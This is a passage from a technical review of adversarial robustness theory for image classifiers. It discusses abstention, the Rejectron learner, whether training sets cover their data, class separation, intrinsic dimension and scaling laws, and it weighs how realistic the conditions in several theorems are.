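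Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, have the classifier abstain on inputs within a distance γ of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary is below t, with the distance counted as negative if the classifier is wrong. The error rate on unmodified inputs is F(γ) if abstentions count as errors. An attacker with perturbations of size ε can cause wrong answers on at most a share F(ε − γ) of inputs.

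The two expressions are F(0) and F(ε) when γ = 0, and F(ε) and F(0) when γ = ε. Abstaining by this rule can therefore swap a classifier's clean and robust errors, but it doesn't reduce both. Laidlaw and Feizi obtained better results by training the classifier and its abstentions together, but without a comparable guarantee.

### Using the test inputs

All these results assume that attacks start from valid inputs and limit how the attacker can change them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops both restrictions. The training examples come from a distribution P, but the test inputs can come from any distribution Q, or an attacker can choose them one by one. To compensate, the learner sees all the test inputs, without labels, before deciding which to abstain on.

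If a classifier has no advance access to the test inputs, an attacker who finds one input it misclassifies can submit that input repeatedly. An ordinary classifier with an option to abstain has no defence against this, because it handles each input without using the others. A classifier with access to all the test inputs can use the repetition as a warning sign.

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. If all the training examples are labeled 0, the interval must lie in a gap between them or beyond the outermost ones. The learner can reject every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answer 0 everywhere else. Since the interval lies in one gap, the learner makes at most k errors, whatever the attacker submits.

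Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this in an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains a classifier h from a known set that contains the correct one. It then looks for another classifier in the set that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees on many of the test inputs. We can't tell from the training labels which classifier is right, so Rejectron rejects every test input on which they disagree. It repeats this until no classifier in the set disagrees with h on more than a small share of the test inputs that remain.

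For a set with VC dimension d and n inputs of each kind, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/η)/n.

With probability at least 1 − η, Rejectron mislabels at most 2ε* of inputs from Q and rejects at most ε* of inputs from P. For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and η = 0.05, these limits are 6.8 and 3.4 per cent. Lowering them to 2 and 1 per cent takes about 14 million inputs from each of P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slow improvement is unavoidable in general, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

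The limit on rejections applies to P, not to the test distribution Q. If an attacker replaces 30 per cent of ordinary inputs, Rejectron may reject all the replacements. If Q and P have no inputs in common, Rejectron may reject every test input. This guarantee is therefore much weaker than a guarantee of high robust accuracy.

Earlier guarantees for distribution shift often required the support of the test distribution Q to lie within that of the training distribution P. Rejectron doesn't require this, but it needs a restricted set of classifiers. If the set contains every possible classifier, some member disagrees with h on all the test inputs outside the training set. Rejectron then rejects all of those inputs and works only as a look-up table for the training set.

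The guarantee's allowance for some errors is also important. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Kivinen showed in 1990 that a learner that must never give a wrong answer can need exponentially many examples to learn even rectangles, with identical training and test distributions.

### Imperfect classifiers and computing time

Rejectron's main guarantee assumes that some classifier in the set is perfect on both distributions. If the best classifier has a combined error of λ on P and Q, no learner can in general guarantee an error rate below a constant times λ/η while rejecting at most a share η of inputs from P. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this limit holds even with unlimited data and computing time. If λ is 0.1 per cent and η is 5 per cent, the limit is on the order of 2 per cent, or 20 times λ. The same paper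 shows how to build a learner that rejects individual inputs from a simpler one that can only accept or reject the whole test distribution.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies this approach to systems that imitate an expert's actions and can hand control back to the expert. It argues that any guarantee under arbitrary changes must either assume some structure or allow the system to decline to act.

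Rejectron can also take too long to run, because it relies on a routine that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset, which can be intractable even for simple sets of classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids this routine when P is a known distribution with suitable mathematical properties. The algorithm looks for polynomials that take large values much more often on test inputs than on training inputs, and rejects the inputs that produce those large values.

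One case in their paper concerns rules that use "or" to join several "and" conditions on yes-or-no features. If P is uniform over d features, the best earlier algorithm for a rule of size s took time d to a power of roughly √s. The new algorithm reduces that power to roughly log²s. The test distribution can still be anything, but P must be something like a uniform or normal distribution, and the distribution of photographs is neither uniform nor normal.

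## Do real training sets cover their data?

Nobody can check directly whether a training set covers its data, because nobody has a list of the valid inputs. Researchers have instead measured quantities related to coverage, such as accuracy on new images, the distance from new images to the training set, and the number of dimensions in which images vary.

### Test accuracy

Gal and Smith treat high accuracy on test images as evidence of coverage. In Appendix A, they argue this for a perfect classifier f. Suppose every valid input has only one possible label, and f has zero expected error, so it labels almost every valid input correctly. If a transformation t preserves labels, then x and t(x) have the same label, and f gives that label to both. So f is invariant to t on almost all inputs: f(x) = f(t(x)).

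This conclusion is about the classifier, and the argument for it does not involve the training set. For example, the rule that separates the concentric spheres at a distance of 1.15 from the origin makes no errors and is invariant to every rotation, but it needs no training examples. Perfect accuracy is therefore no evidence that a training set covers every valid input. Gal and Smith acknowledge at the end of the appendix that full coverage requires a separate assumption, that every valid input is a transformed copy of some training example.

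Even the claim about invariance needs a restriction on t. Definition 2 permits a transformation that maps every cat image to one particular photograph. If a single photograph has zero probability, f can mislabel it and still have zero expected error, even though f(t(x)) is wrong for every cat image x. The argument works if t preserves the data distribution, because then t can't map many inputs to a few unlikely ones.

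Real classifiers make some errors, which weakens the argument further. Suppose 99 per cent of photographs are upright, and a network labels all of these correctly but gets every upside-down photograph wrong. The network is 99 per cent accurate, but turning a photograph upside down always changes whether its answer is right. If upside-down photographs were as common as upright ones, 99 per cent accuracy would guarantee that the network gave a photograph and its upside-down copy the same answer at least 98 per cent of the time.

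Test accuracy is better evidence about the acceptance rate, which is what Gal and Smith usually mean by "coverage". Their dropout network classified more than 99 per cent of MNIST's test images correctly, and they report that networks of this kind are usually confident about test images. Such a network will probably accept most new digits from the same source. But random tests can miss rare errors, as 20 million tests did on the spheres, and they never include inputs outside the support.

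### Distance from the training set

Adversarial training corrects errors around training images, so it should protect a test image less well if no training image is nearby. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this on networks trained by the standard method. They defined the distance from a test image x to the training set as

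D(x) = (1/5) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖,

where h(x) is the list of numbers by which a late layer of a network represents x, and the sum is over the five training images closest to x in that representation. They avoided measuring distances between pixels because these often fail to reflect how similar two images are.

The attacks were run only on test images that the network classified correctly. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, they tended to succeed more often on images with a larger D. The trend was similar whether h came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, and on CIFAR-10 it also held with up to 1,000 neighbours instead of five. This fits the idea that gaps in the training set make a network less robust, but the cause could also be that unusual images are harder to classify robustly even when similar training images exist.

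Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets. The last column below gives estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distributions of training and test images differ.

| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel | Test accuracy | Successful attacks | Average distance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.1% | 6.4% | 0.42 | 0.046 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 0.40 | 0.119 |
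| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 87.0% | 37.9% | 0.67 | 0.571 |

Attacks succeeded more often where the divergence was larger. But the comparison covers only three datasets, and the attacks had a different size limit on each. Ranking by average distance instead of divergence also reverses the order of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The comparison does show that test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, since the Fashion-MNIST network was less accurate than the MNIST network but harder to attack.

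Zhang and colleagues call an image a "blind spot" if it is valid and correctly classified but far from the training data, so that a small change can still fool an adversarially trained network. They state that about half of CIFAR-10's test images are in blind spots, but they seem to have counted vulnerable images rather than distant ones. In their results, 13 per cent of the test images were misclassified without an attack and another 33 per cent with one, for a total of 46 per cent. The figure therefore doesn't independently measure how much of CIFAR-10 the training set leaves uncovered.

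### Creating blind spots

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced each pixel value x (between −0.5 and 0.5) in MNIST's test images with αx + β, which slightly alters the contrast and can turn the background grey. People can still read the digits easily, and the network's accuracy stayed between 98.1 and 98.5 per cent, but attacks succeeded far more often. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, their success rate rose from 9.7 to 75.2 per cent.

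The balls around training examples suggest a simple explanation. The network was trained against changes of up to 0.3, so a black background pixel never rose above −0.2 during training. Multiplying the image by 0.9 raises that pixel from −0.5 to −0.45, and an attack of size 0.3 can then raise it to −0.15, which is 0.05 above its training maximum. Similarly, a white pixel can fall 0.05 below its training minimum.

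Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter attack limit, reduced in proportion to the contrast. For each combination, the next table shows the calculated distance that black and white pixels move beyond their training range, alongside the success rate that Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Contrast factor α | Attack limit | Distance beyond training range | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 9.7% |
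| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 94.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 98.6% |

The success rate rises steadily with this distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's condition for the ball-based learner gives a reason to expect this. If the balls are no larger than the attack, they cannot cover every attack on a valid input that differs at all from the nearest training example. The network apparently learned to resist changes almost exactly as large as those in its training, and even a slight loss of contrast left it no margin.

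After the contrast was reduced to 0.7, nearly every attack on MNIST succeeded, but the distribution of distances measured by D barely changed. The layer that supplies h may be largely insensitive to contrast, which helps the network recognise the digits but makes D unsuitable for checking a cover in pixel space. So both experiments support the importance of nearby training examples, but in different senses of "nearby", and neither gives a value of δ that could be used in a theorem.

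### Distance between classes

The theorems on δ-covers also need a gap between the classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured this gap in four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of ImageNet's classes. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

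| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size, so attacks on two images from different classes in these collections can't produce the same image. This is also true on MNIST for the larger attack size of 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues used.

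Yang and colleagues excluded a few images to obtain these figures. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, so the smallest distance in the full training set is zero. They removed both copies and one very noisy image from the set of 73,257. They also removed three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. This is reasonable if the problem is careless labelling, but a theorem that requires a minimum distance requires it for rare images too.

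The smallest distance between images of different classes in a sample can overestimate the separation of the supports but never underestimate it. Adding images can only reduce the overestimate, which can be large in high dimensions. If we draw 10,000 random points from each of the concentric spheres, the closest two points of different classes are typically about 1.4 apart, while the spheres are 0.3 apart.

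Yang and colleagues measured the distance from examples to the nearest example of another class. By that measure, a sparse training set tends to look better separated than a dense one. For example, a training set of one cat photograph and one dog photograph is well separated but covers almost nothing. Checking a δ-cover would require the distance from each valid input to the nearest training example of any class.

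Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. This classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class support, which requires knowing every valid input of every class. They note that it is the same as nearest neighbour only when the class supports are known or the sample is infinite. So separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, and coverage is one way of finding it from examples. They also say that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution unless the data represent its support.

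Later measurements add little to the evidence on separation. *OCCAM* (2024) found that images of different classes in the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset were typically some distance apart, both in pixel space and in the feature spaces of several networks. But any two different images are some distance apart in pixel space, so the size of the gap matters more than its existence.

Separation is also a poor predictor of how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered MNIST's images in several ways. Networks were generally more robust when the classes were farther apart, but some datasets with equal distances between classes led to different robust accuracies. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) used separation to choose the size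 of training perturbations. The best size was less than a fifth of the separation-based size on CIFAR-10, but about twice the separation-based size on a two-dimensional dataset.

### How many dimensions must the examples cover?

The number of examples in a δ-cover depends mainly on the dimension of the data manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* estimates that dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of points inside it in one dimension, but multiplies it by about 1,000 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, an image's tenth-nearest neighbour is therefore only slightly farther away than its nearest one.

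If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

1 / [average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1],

and the estimate for the whole collection combines the values at many images. The result depends on k, the number of neighbours. The table gives the range for k between 3 and 20. Its last column shows how many points a square grid would have along each dimension if it had as many points as the training set.

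| Dataset | Estimated dimension | Training images | Points per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7–13 | 60,000 | 4.8–2.3 |
| SVHN | 9–19 | 73,257 | 3.5–1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 | 50,000 | 2.3–1.5 |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 1.28 million | 1.7–1.4 |

A grid with two points per dimension distinguishes only "low" from "high" in each direction. Even at the lowest estimates of their dimension, CIFAR-10 has barely enough images for such a grid, and ImageNet has too few. For a cube with sides of length 1 and δ = 0.1, the grid formula gives about 70 million examples in 7 dimensions and 2 × 10¹⁶ in 13. The real manifolds aren't cubes, and nobody knows how large they are in units of δ, so these counts only indicate the scale of the problem.

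The estimates are uncertain. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, and the paper acknowledges that this may not be true of photographs. It also requires neighbours close enough that the manifold looks flat between them, and in a training set too sparse to cover the manifold, even the nearest neighbours may be too far apart. Brown and colleagues later found that different classes have different dimensions, which a single figure for the whole collection does not show.

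To test the method, the researchers used BigGAN to generate pictures of basenji dogs, varying only ten of the numbers that control its output. The true dimension of this set of images was therefore at most ten, and the estimates came close to ten. This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appear to have more dimensions, and their images don't come from a known smooth function.

In further experiments, networks needed more images to reach a given accuracy when the manifold had more dimensions, while changing the number of pixels had little effect. The paper takes the success of networks with small training sets as a sign that image manifolds have very few dimensions. The estimates support that, but they are too high for the training sets to be fine covers. The best networks of the time classified more than 99 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, so they must have generalised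 across large gaps between training images.

### What more examples change

If gaps in the training set cause adversarial examples, adding training images should make such examples rarer. Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this separately for errors on and off the data manifold in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). To know the manifold exactly, they built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Six parameters control each letter's position, shear, size and rotation. The manifold therefore consists of 10,000 six-dimensional surfaces, one for each letter in each typeface.

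An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered image that the classifier mislabels even though the original label is still the most probable. On FONTS, Stutz, Hein and Schiele searched for such images by changing only the six numbers, so every result was a properly formed letter. An ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

In one set of experiments, as the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, networks made fewer errors on new images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks remained about as successful, except against networks that also used adversarial training, where more images reduced their success. The results were similar on images of handwritten characters and clothing, for which generative networks had to approximate the manifold.

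The largest training set averaged four images per surface, far too few to cover six dimensions finely, so on-manifold robustness improved long before the images could form a good cover. Off the manifold, the results match the theory of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, in which ordinary training leaves a network fragile in directions in which the data don't vary, however many examples it trains on.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as accuracy on new images. The two were closely related in their experiments, but the rare errors on the concentric spheres show that a classifier can be accurate on new points without being robust on the manifold.

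Adversarial training on FONTS also needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. The paper attributes this to the model also having to learn to resist patterns that never occur in valid images.

### Hundreds of millions of synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but generative models trained on such images can produce as many more as a researcher has the computing power to generate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used generated images to study adversarial training on a much larger scale. The best network had 93.68 per cent clean accuracy, and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Six years earlier, the adversarially trained network in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments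 had scored about 87 and 47 per cent.

The network was trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different synthetic images. About one sample in eight was a real image. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7 per cent robust accuracy, so most of the gain didn't depend on including real images. Part of the improvement since 2018 came from larger networks and better training methods rather than the additional images.

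Even this many images would not reduce the gaps between examples much. If the synthetic images spread evenly over the manifold, 6,000 times as many would halve the spacing in 13 dimensions and reduce it by less than 30 per cent in 26. A generator can also miss kinds of image that were rare or absent in its own training data, and generating more images won't supply them.

To separate the effects of size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with between 6 and 316 million adjustable numbers, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula for the loss, a measure of error on clean and attacked images together, has the form

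L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Adding images reduces only the middle term, and enlarging the network reduces only the first. Poorer synthetic images increase both E and B, so they leave a higher loss that no quantity of data can remove.

With unlimited perfect images and an unlimited network, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times as many as the best network used. The prediction extends the fitted curve far beyond the experiments, and a better training method could change the curve. It is still good evidence that adding images alone is an impractical way to reach that accuracy.

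The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, which ranks networks by their accuracy under a set of four attacks called AutoAttack, has barely changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 networks on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The lack of change may be partly due to a lack of new entries, so it doesn't prove that 73.71 per cent is close to the limit of current methods.

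### Images that change class

Some of the remaining errors may not be real errors. Attacks succeeded against Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 test images. The team showed the altered images to three of its members and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, and judged 727 invalid because too few of these viewers could recognise the original class. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network because the picture now seemed to show something else.

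If people would correctly label all the altered images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90 per cent, close to the predicted limit for networks. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent. Three viewers from the same team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the closeness of the human estimate to the predicted limit may be partly luck. Still, the study shows that 100 per cent is the wrong target for this test.

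In CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the attack size of 0.031. Yet changes of only 0.031 produced pictures that most viewers assigned to another class. If such a picture counts as a valid image of its new class, the true separation is at most 0.031, and theorems that require classes to be more than twice the attack size apart don't apply to CIFAR-10 for this attack size. The larger gap may still be correct if the distribution's support includes only pictures that the original data collection could have produced, but one can't choose between these definitions from the data alone.

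## How can one tell a natural condition from a convenient one?

Measurements can show that a condition fails on a particular dataset, but not whether it was reasonable to assume. Theorists often use "weak", "mild" and "natural" interchangeably to describe their conditions.

A condition is *weak* if it excludes little. It is *natural* if there is a reason to expect it to hold apart from the theorem, such as a law of physics or the way people collected the data. It is *convenient* if the main reason to assume it is that the proof needs it.

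A strong condition can be natural. An example is the condition that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Almost no function of the atoms' positions satisfies this condition, because the equality must be exact for every molecule and every rotation, but physics gives a good reason to believe that energy does.

A weak condition can be unnatural. Suppose a proof works only if the number of training examples isn't a multiple of 1,000. That excludes just one number in a thousand, but nothing about collecting photographs makes the condition likely to hold, and people often choose round numbers for dataset sizes. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so neither meets the condition.

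Every condition in a theorem helps the proof, so being useful in the proof is not by itself an objection to a condition. For example, assuming normally distributed noise shortens many proofs, but such noise is also what one should expect when many small, independent disturbances add up.

### Lessons from clustering

Computer scientists have met the same problem in clustering, which means dividing data into groups without using labels. A common version, k-means, looks for k centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Finding the best centres is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly on every input, yet simple methods usually work well in practice. One explanation is that nobody needs to cluster data without clear groups, and data with clear groups are easy to cluster. To prove the second claim, theorists have to define "clear groups".

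Ben-David (2015), in *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions*, lists four requirements for a definition of clusterable data. It should be reasonable to assume that a large share of the inputs people care about satisfy the definition. A fast algorithm should find a good clustering of any input that satisfies it. It should be possible to test quickly whether a given input satisfies it. Some method already in common use should work on every input that does. He considers the last two requirements more debatable than the first two.

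He then worked out what several published conditions imply about distances. One of them compares how closely the best clustering with k centres fits the data with how closely the best clustering with k − 1 centres does. The fast algorithm that relies on this condition is guaranteed to work only if the centres are at least 200 times as far apart as the average point is from its own centre. If points lay 1 centimetre from their centres on average, the centres would have to be at least 2 metres apart, and the clusters would be obvious by eye.

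The figure of 200 came from constants hidden in the original theorem, which sounds much milder as stated. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) also considers conditions of this kind rather extreme. Ben-David left open whether any condition meets all four requirements, or even the two he considers essential, and *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) poses the same question.

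Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, describes a similar test. A theorist proves that an algorithm does well on inputs with some property, then argues that real inputs have that property. The argument can rest on measurements or on a model of how such inputs arise. The property needn't be easy to check, but there should be a plausible explanation of why real inputs would have it.

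Roughgarden's main example is a cache, a small fast memory that holds k pages of data. If a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, the request misses, and the computer has to fetch that page and discard another. An adversary who controls the requests can make every one miss, but real programs tend to request the same pages again soon. Suppose that any n requests in a row involve at most √n different pages, rounded up. If the cache always discards the page that has gone unused for longest, then in the long run at most one request in k + 1 misses. For a cache of 10,000 pages, this is 0.01 per cent. Roughgarden gives 1 per cent, which is true but a hundred times looser than his formula. Programs that repeat themselves less still get a guarantee, but a weaker one.

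Balcan and White (2017) point out in *Clustering under Local Stability* that several algorithms designed around an all-or-nothing stability condition can give arbitrarily bad results when only a small part of the data violates it. Their own algorithms keep an ordinary worst-case guarantee and also recover each stable group, even if other groups are unstable.

Conditions that nobody can check also make a theorem harder to use. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that replacing a pessimistic theorem with one that has stronger conditions leaves us with algorithms that work only if we know those conditions hold. It proposes choosing algorithms by their results on past problems instead. But this also assumes something about the data, namely that past problems resemble future ones.

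### What an assumption claims

Economists have long argued about unrealistic assumptions. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, distinguishes three kinds. The assumption that a country has no foreign trade, for example, may be a *negligibility* assumption (trade has too little effect to matter), a *domain* assumption (the theory applies only to countries without trade), or a *heuristic* assumption (it only makes the theory easier to develop). Musgrave suspected that critics can push an assumption from negligibility to domain and then to heuristic without anyone noticing.

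In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki uses the same example of trade and adds that what is negligible depends on the purpose. Trade may be negligible for a rough forecast of inflation but not for a precise one. He treats assumptions that make a problem tractable as a separate kind. They make the mathematics easier, but that is a fact about research rather than the economy, so it can't by itself justify applying the result to a real country.

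The same distinctions apply to class separation. SVHN's classes are well separated except for three images. Ignoring those three is a negligibility assumption, which is reasonable for average accuracy but risky if an attacker can choose which image to alter. Treating separation as a domain assumption excludes the original SVHN from the theorem. Treating it as a heuristic assumption may allow a clear first proof, but that proof gives no guarantee for SVHN.

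Gal and Smith use coverage in more than one of these ways. In their theory, full coverage is part of an ideal that real networks only approach. When they conclude from experiments that coverage isn't the main difficulty, they are claiming that the gaps in coverage are negligible. High test accuracy supports this for random inputs, but not for inputs an attacker has picked.

### Six questions

These criteria, together with the ways in which a theorem can be empty, suggest six questions to ask about a condition:

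1. Does anything satisfy it?
2. Do real data satisfy it, at least nearly?
3. Can anyone check it without first knowing whether the conclusion holds?
4. Do small violations do only small harm?
5. How close is it to being necessary?
6. Does it merely restate the conclusion?

None of these tests depends on whether the condition sounds mild. Several theorems about adversarial examples seem to contradict each other until one puts numbers into their mild-sounding conditions.

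### Theorems that seem to conflict

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with n pixel values as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. For a given class, let U be its highest probability density, where an even spread over the cube has density 1. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

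1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The paper prints 2π instead of π in the exponent, but the geometric inequality it relies on gives only π.)

The proof compares volumes. The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, and in high dimensions almost all of the cube is close to any set that large. Images safe from attack must therefore fit into a tiny volume, and the bound on density limits their total probability.

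If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1. With ε = 1, at least 99.3 per cent of its images are then misclassified or open to attack. A change of size 1 is small in 10,000 dimensions, where two random points in the cube are typically 41 apart.

The theorem requires only that U be finite, but its bound is informative only if U is small enough, which excludes many class distributions in high dimensions. If a class fills a cube with sides of 0.999 instead of 1, its volume in 10,000 dimensions is about 1/22,000 of the original, so U is about 22,000 and the bound for ε = 1 is below zero. Even for ε = 10, sides of 0.96 make the bound uninformative.

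Shafahi and colleagues recognise that their bound may not constrain classifiers when the data are packed into a small volume. They enlarged MNIST's digits to 56 by 56 pixels, to give them about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10's photographs, and found that networks were still far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. They think at least part of the difference arises because the photographs are more spread out. They conclude that it is ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

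Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Their inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. They prove that at least one class must then have nearly all its probability in a set with volume at most

C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. They call such a class concentrated.

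This necessary condition is weaker than it looks. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.01, the set can have at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the volume C. But a ball of radius 0.99 has only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the classifier assigns the whole ball of radius 1 to one class, that class can be spread evenly over the ball of radius 0.99 inside it and still count as concentrated.

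Concentration isn't sufficient for robustness, since two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define *strong* concentration, which requires each class to have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of each class to lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. Despite its name, the definition doesn't limit the volume of these sets. The robustness comes from the gaps between them, so strong concentration is a form of class separation that allows exceptions.

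In their main example, the data lie on a high-dimensional sphere. Class 1 occupies a small cap around a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound for spheres guarantees nothing. If a classifier's boundary runs along the edge of the cap, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can fool it on a tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2. Moving the boundary out to 0.11 would protect that tenth too and add almost no error on class 2, which has hardly any probability so close to P. A nearly perfect robust classifier therefore exists even though the supports of the two classes touch.

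The word "concentration" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Pal and colleagues use it to mean that the probability is packed into a small volume, which can prevent adversarial examples if the data lie in separate small regions. *Concentration of measure* means that the neighbourhood of any sizeable set contains almost all the probability, as happens when points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Almost every point is then close to an error if the set of errors is sizeable. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several proofs that use this property to show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

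Expansion, the condition in Wei and colleagues' theorem on self-training, resembles concentration of measure and has the same drawback. It helps correct errors because a small set of errors has many correctly labelled neighbours. But if a classifier still misclassifies 1 per cent of a class and the expansion factor is 3, at least 3 per cent of the class are neighbours of an error.

### Robustness of the best classifier

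These theorems concern either every classifier or the existence of a good one. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) study the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class at each input and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. Its robustness depends on the shapes of the classes.

Suppose both classes are spherical normal distributions with the same spread, and their centres are far apart relative to that spread. Almost every input is then about half the distance between the centres from the boundary, in any number of dimensions. This is consistent with the result of Shafahi and colleagues. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in each of 10,000 pixels, the peak density U is about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, so their bound is vacuous for every ε up to 66.

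The optimal classifier can be fragile if the classes have different spreads. Suppose the classes differ only in one direction, where both are centred at zero but class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.001 and class 2 has one of 1. Class 2 becomes more probable only 0.0037 from the centre, so a tiny step changes the optimal answer for almost any input from class 1. The new answer is optimal because an input at that position is more likely to come from class 2. Whether the shifted input counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition.

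Richardson and Weiss tested this on realistic images with a known distribution. They fitted mixtures of normal distributions to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new images from these mixtures. When they gave all the components the same small variance off the manifold, the optimal classifier was robust. For example, an attacker had to change an image by 3.14 on average to alter the optimal classifier's answer about whether a face was smiling, but by only 0.86 to alter the answer of a convolutional network trained on the same kind of images. Training on up to a million images didn't make such networks significantly more robust. For a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary far from the training examples, the required change was 2.23 with a suitable measure of similarity between images. The data therefore allowed a robust classifier, but training the network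 didn't produce one.

Robustness can also be impossible for a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses such limits, which follow from the data and the attack alone. Suppose each cat image is paired with an equally probable dog image 0.01 away. An attacker who can move images by 0.005 can turn both images in a pair into the same image. Any classifier gets at least one of them wrong, so its robust error is at least 50 per cent.

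Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks of any fixed depth if their weights are random. Random weights are a natural condition for a network before training, but training makes them less random.

### When a condition is equivalent to its conclusion

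A theorem applies more widely when its sufficient condition is weaker, but weakness can't be the only aim. The weakest condition that guarantees robustness is robustness itself, and a theorem with that condition would be true but useless.

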